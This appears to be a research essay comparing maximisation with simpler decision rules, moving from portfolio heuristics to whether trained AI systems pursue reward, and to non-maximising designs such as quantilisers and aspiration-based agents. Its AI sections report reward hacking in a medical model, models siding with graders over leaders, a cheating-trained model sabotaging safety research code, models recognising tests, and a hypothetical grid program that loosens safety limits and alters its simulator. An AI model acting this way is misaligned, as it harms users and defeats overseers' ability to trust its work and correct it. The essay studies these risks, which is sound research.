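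Extreme doubt can also lead a maximiser to equal division. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a 2012 proof that if an investor distrusts her probabilities and so chooses the portfolio with the best worst case, her best portfolio approaches equal shares as her distrust grows without limit. Yuan and Zhou found that equal division also becomes optimal with a very large number of assets if one common factor drives all their returns and the remaining risks cancel out.

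These results are evidence against one way of pursuing a maximum, which is to estimate every quantity, treat the estimates as true and optimise, but not against maximisation as a standard. Every comparison in this literature uses a score, such as a Sharpe ratio or the share of correct guesses, and equal division and take-the-best are impressive because they sometimes score higher. An investor who adopts equal division for this reason is choosing the rule she expects to do best. Gigerenzer's evidence is much more damaging to the claim that capable agents compute a maximum, since an agent that did so from ten years of prices would often do worse than one that divided its money equally.

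### Choosing the right rule

An agent with several rules still has to know which one fits its environment, and learning this from data brings back the problem that the simple rules avoid. Devanathan and colleagues tried letting their optimiser pick its own settings each year according to what had worked over the previous five. Its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.93, compared with leaving the settings alone. (The fixed settings had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose them after seeing how the period turned out.)

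Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, offer a test of whether equal weights suit the environment. Equal weights give the lowest possible variance exactly when every row of the covariance matrix, the table of how the items vary together, has the same sum. With two funds, this means that they are equally volatile. They applied the test to 13 forecasts of the return on American shares, using a method that mixes equal weights with estimated ones and uses more of the equal weights when the condition nearly holds. The mix was almost entirely equal weights for forecasts one month ahead, and less so for longer periods. At one month, it could predict better than a simple historical average even where equal weights and estimated weights each did worse. But applying the test requires estimating the covariances, and these estimates contain errors too.

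Even equal division requires a choice of which assets to divide the money between. A saver who splits her money evenly will put 80% into shares if her pension plan offers four share funds and one bond fund, but 20% if it offers one share fund and four bond funds. The rule has no variance once the list of assets is fixed, but the list may matter more than anything she could have estimated.

People can learn which rule to use if they find out quickly how well it worked. In a 2006 experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, participants repeatedly guessed which of two companies was more creditworthy. Those who were told the right answer each time moved towards take-the-best where it worked well, and towards adding up the cues where that worked better. Someone saving for a pension doesn't get such quick feedback. She may want the rule with the highest expected result, but she can't work out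 which rule that is unless she can put probabilities on the kinds of market she may face. A Bayesian would tell her to choose some probabilities anyway, but Savage's theory permits almost any that are consistent, so the theory doesn't settle whether she should use equal shares or the optimiser.

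## Whether trained AI systems maximise reward, and designs that do not

Engineers write down an AI system's reward before they train it, whereas nobody can look up a saver's reward. The engineers use the reward to change the system during training, but that does not establish that the finished system pursues the reward, or even represents it.

### What reward does during training

Many AI systems learn by policy-gradient methods, a family that includes PPO, the algorithm that learned the coin bet. The system takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and receives a reward $R$. The training program then changes the system's parameters $\theta$:

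$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha R\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a|s)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the change in the parameters that makes this action more likely in this state. The reward only multiplies this change, as does the step size $\alpha$.

Reward can change a robot's behaviour even if the robot doesn't represent reward. Suppose a robot can pick up a piece of rubbish or drive past it, and the probability that it picks it up is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=0$ this probability is 50%, and the gradient of its logarithm is 0.5. If the robot picks up the rubbish and gets a reward of 1, then with a learning rate of $\alpha=1$, $\theta$ rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A reward of 2 would raise the probability to 73%, and a reward of 0 would leave it unchanged.

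On average, these updates move the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, which is why textbooks describe training as maximisation. But in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that the trained system usually won't aim at reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

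Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in the bin. Each reward leads to an update that strengthens whatever led the robot to the bin, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no habit of trying to press it. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to pursue button presses instead of binning rubbish.

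Some learning algorithms have been proven to find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that the proofs rely on conditions that fail in the real world, where no sensible agent tries every action. If the untrained robot presses the button in only one episode in a million, it has a 0.1% chance of pressing it even once in 1,000 episodes, even if a press would earn 100. A reward that the robot never receives can't change it. One early press could change it a great deal, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach at first.

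One objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the bin. Similarly, evolution selected animals for reproduction and produced animals that like sweet food. This is a good argument that reward need not become the goal, but it still could, since pursuing reward also earns reward. Turner accepts that training on many different tasks might favour this goal, because a liking for reward helps with all of them, not only with one kind, such as mazes.

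Turner also restricts the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. A program like AlphaZero is designed to pursue its reward, since it searches for moves that lead to a win. Language models are a harder case because their pretraining text discusses rewards, graders and tests, so reinforcement learning may strengthen reasoning about reward that they have already learned. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

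### Higher scores and worse answers

Systems often raise their reward in ways their designers did not intend. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medical questions. Another model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria the answer met. Training raised the score on criteria of this kind from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria written by doctors and not used in training, the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

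When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

This happened largely because the reward was a sum of points for separate items. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care could earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to add. The researchers checked this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

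They then rewrote the criteria as a few groups. To earn credit for a group, an answer had to meet all its criteria and avoid a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. A model trained on this reward scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, better than 26.0 but still well below the untrained model. The damage also depended on the subject. In creative writing, two AI judges preferred the trained model to the untrained one almost every time.

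The medical model became better at earning its reward, but this isn't evidence that it was trying to earn it. If padded outputs tend to score highly, training reinforces padding, so even a model with no concept of a grader could learn to pad.

### Models that follow the grader

To find out whether a model pursues its grader's approval, an experimenter has to make the grader's wishes conflict with somebody else's. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this at the research organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and the company's leaders dislike it. In the other's, the two have swapped views. The measure is the difference in how often the two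 copies show the behaviour:

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader for, leaders against})-\text{rate}(\text{grader against, leaders for})$$

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the leaders, and zero if it ignores both. The documents must describe conflicting wishes because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same. The researchers also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

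They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version also sided with the grader more often on average in 14 coding tests, where the disagreement was over trivial matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

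This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue something close to its reward, but it doesn't quite show what Turner doubted. In the promise task, finishing the work also earns the grader's approval, so the model never has to choose between them. The coding tests come closer, because the style that earns the grader's approval differs from the one users want. But the test results would be the same whether the model sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

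Training a model to cheat in one way can affect its behaviour in other settings. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model which had learned to cheat in realistic coding exercises also tried to sabotage safety research code in 12% of trials. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it still cheated but largely stopped misbehaving elsewhere. The model received the same kind of reward for cheating in both cases, yet it learned something different. This supports Turner's view that reward alone doesn't determine a system's goals.

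More recent models show signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. But newer models are harder to test. GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and answered in the style the user preferred. A model that seeks approval would do the same if it guessed that the testers disapprove of approval-seeking.

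### Consistent preferences and respect for limits

A model could maximise something other than its training reward. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between two events from a list of hundreds. They then fitted a single utility number to each event to predict the choices, allowing for some randomness. These numbers predicted the choices of larger models better, and larger models' ratings of gambles were also closer to the expected utility of the outcomes.

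Larger models therefore came closer to being maximisers in the wide sense, which requires only consistency. However, they were answering hypothetical questions. A person can rank possible futures consistently and do nothing to bring any of them about, so the study is weak evidence about how models behave when given a task.

In a 2025 study, Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose gave language models simple simulated tasks in which the right amount of a resource was a fixed target, like the setpoints that may guide an animal's eating. The models often kept to the target for many steps, then drifted into taking as much as they could. Nobody had rewarded them for taking more, though the behaviour looks like maximisation. They may simply have fallen into repeating and extending their own earlier actions.

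### A maximiser with the wrong objective

If a system did maximise its written reward, mistakes in that reward would matter much more. Such mistakes are common. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, points out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. A trading program rewarded for making money has this defect, since its owner wants the money for other things.

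A second paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), gives the example of a program that manages the software of an electricity grid. The program earns reward for few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable program could therefore raise its reward by loosening the limits and altering the simulator, until there is a catastrophic blackout. The operator could forbid both tricks once she thought of them, but there may be far too many others to list.

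The researchers compare two kinds of ignorant agent. The first knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes, so it is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second understands its environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary objective, and may rearrange the world to suit that objective. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values the two agents achieve.

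Suppose the designer's true reward is $r^*$ and a highly capable agent maximises an approximation, $\hat r$. Marklund and colleagues prove that, to avoid catastrophe on average, $\hat r$ must contain a minimum amount of information about $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D(v\,\|\,b)$$

Here $v$ is the safety threshold, and $b$ is slightly above the value of maximising an arbitrary objective. $D$ is the relative entropy between a coin that lands heads with probability $v$ and one that does so with probability $b$. The most important quantity is $p$. A capable agent trying to bring about a particular outcome would succeed with some probability, averaged over the environments it might face, and $p$ is the highest such probability for any outcome. If $p$ is tiny, the designer can't describe only one safe outcome, because it will probably be out of reach. She needs a list of roughly $1/p$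 alternatives.

With a threshold of 0.5 and $b=0.01$, $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, a small file. If $p$ is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding program might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. How worrying the theorem is therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

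The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and the objective depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. The agent knows its environment and finds the exact maximum. The least realistic assumption is that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other, because somebody who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that most blackouts are.

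A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. The researchers argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes are probably about equally hard to reach. This reasoning seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could nearly always find some way to keep the lights on, so $p$ for that group would be close to 1. A defender of the theorem could correctly answer that such a broad group contains both good and terrible outcomes.

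The third theorem is more encouraging. It shows that even a little information can help an agent do better than one that knows nothing, given a suitable approximation containing that much information and a suitable limit on optimisation. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies are better than others in the real environment. The limited agent maximises the approximate reward minus a penalty for moving away from those uninformed policies, much like the earlier formula that accounts for the effort of thinking. But the theorem proves only that a suitable limit exists, and a designer would still have to find it.

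Engineers usually stop a system's training before they release it, so the released system isn't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to such systems. The o3 experiments are some reason for concern, since a model's tendency to pursue approval can carry over from training to other tasks. But the experiments don't show the exact maximisation that the proof requires.

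### Choosing at random from the better options

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a design that limits optimisation directly. It first considers a program that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, an AI safety institute, proposed instead a quantiliser, which uses a distribution $\gamma$ of actions that its designers trust, such as the things a human trader might do. The quantiliser ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their probabilities under $\gamma$.

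A quantiliser with $q=0.1$ discards 90% of the distribution, so each action that remains becomes ten times as likely as before. In general, no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely. If $c(a)$ is the harm from action $a$, which can be zero but not negative, and $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantiliser chooses it, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

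The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the harm from copying the human traders. This bound holds for every kind of harm, so the designers don't need to know which kinds to look for.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the traders' strategies would crash the market, and these also look the most profitable. A maximiser would certainly choose one of them. The table shows what a quantiliser would do if the expected profits were normally distributed. Profits are in standard deviations above the average strategy.

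| Fraction $q$ | Average profit | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the traders) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | certain |

The first tenfold cut in $q$ raises the average profit by 1.75 with little extra risk. Later cuts add less profit and much more risk. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. The guarantee caps the probability of each action, so an agent maximises expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

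The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. If ordinary traders already do serious harm, ten times as much could be intolerable. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because a program that makes ten separate decisions with $q=0.1$ could make one particular sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as likely as it would be for a human. The program could avoid this by choosing once among complete plans, but the designers would then need a trustworthy distribution of such plans.

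### Aiming for a target

A different way to avoid maximising is to give the agent a target. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, a forum post, sets out the simplest version, in which the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number. It can do this by mixing policies. If one policy has an expected total of $L$, below the target $E$, and another has an expected total of $H$, above it, the agent follows the higher one with probability

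$$p=\frac{E-L}{H-L}$$

This can be disastrous if the policies are extreme. An agent that had to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities set so that the expected temperature meets the target. The post therefore has the agent mix moderate actions and update its target after each step.

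In the post's example, an agent at home wants 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home and get none, or walk to the market and buy three apples or six. It can also take the bus, which has a 2/3 chance of arriving before the market closes. The agent first works out the range of apples it can expect on average from each action, which is 0 for staying at home, 3 to 6 for walking and 2 to 4 for taking the bus.

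If it considers staying at home and walking, the target lies between the two ranges, so it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples if it does, for an average of 2.5. If it considers the bus, 2.5 is within the range, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so it takes the bus. If it reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It then buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. The overall average is again $\tfrac23\times3.75=2.5$.

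The post includes a proof that the method meets the target on average if the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is possible. The method doesn't guarantee the result on any one occasion, and in this example the agent never gets 2.5 apples.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities and to ranges instead of exact numbers. A shopper could ask for ten apples or oranges in any combination, at no more than €1 each. At every step the agent picks a candidate action freely, then works out how often it must take other actions to keep the averages within the range. It can use this freedom to stay safe, for example by preferring actions that a human would take or that make the total less variable.

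Such an agent doesn't maximise expected utility even on the wide reading. Suppose its target is three apples on average, and it can choose no apples, six apples, or a coin toss between the two. It rejects both certain outcomes and accepts the coin toss, which averages three. A maximiser of expected utility never strictly prefers a gamble to both of its possible results. The agent does compute the highest expected total to work out what is possible, but it doesn't pursue that total.

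### Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a powerful AI system might not be safe even if it settled for a good enough outcome, as Simon's house seller does. An agent that only needs its expected utility to reach a certain level can easily get there by turning itself into a maximiser or building one. If any strategy reaches the level, the strategy with the highest expected utility does too. Similarly, people who need only a modest return on their savings may hire a fund manager who tries to earn as much as possible.

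A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has to change to meet its target. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 or goes on to the next round, where the host offers her 9 and then, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. She therefore has a reason to become a maximiser before the game starts, because she would then wait for the 10 and her expected prize would be 9. But she could instead resolve to turn down the first offer, which is a much smaller change.

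Other readers replied that an agent which is already satisfied has no reason to change. But it has no reason not to change either, and a designer would want more protection than indifference provides. Capping the reward, for example by counting no more than nine paperclips, does not help either, because the agent still maximises the capped reward. If it is 99% sure that it has made nine paperclips, it can still gain by becoming 99.9% sure, and might use enormous resources to recount them.

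An upper limit on the expected total works better. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* by Armstrong describes an agent that must keep its expected utility between two bounds. This gives it a reason not to become a maximiser, which would overshoot the upper bound. Armstrong admits that this agent isn't directly useful, but the targets in Dima and colleagues' designs give the same protection. The protection is incomplete, since an agent could still build a powerful machine to keep the total exactly on target. This risk is one reason to choose among ordinary, mostly safe actions instead of looking for the one that hits the target most precisely.

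MIRI notes that building a maximiser isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise, though it may be a good way to satisfice. If one in a million actions in the trusted distribution would build a dangerous maximiser, a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ builds one with a probability of at most one in 100,000, however useful the maximiser would be. This protection depends on such actions being rare. Engineers and fund managers hand decisions to optimising software every day, so delegating to a maximiser might be common in a distribution copied from their behaviour.
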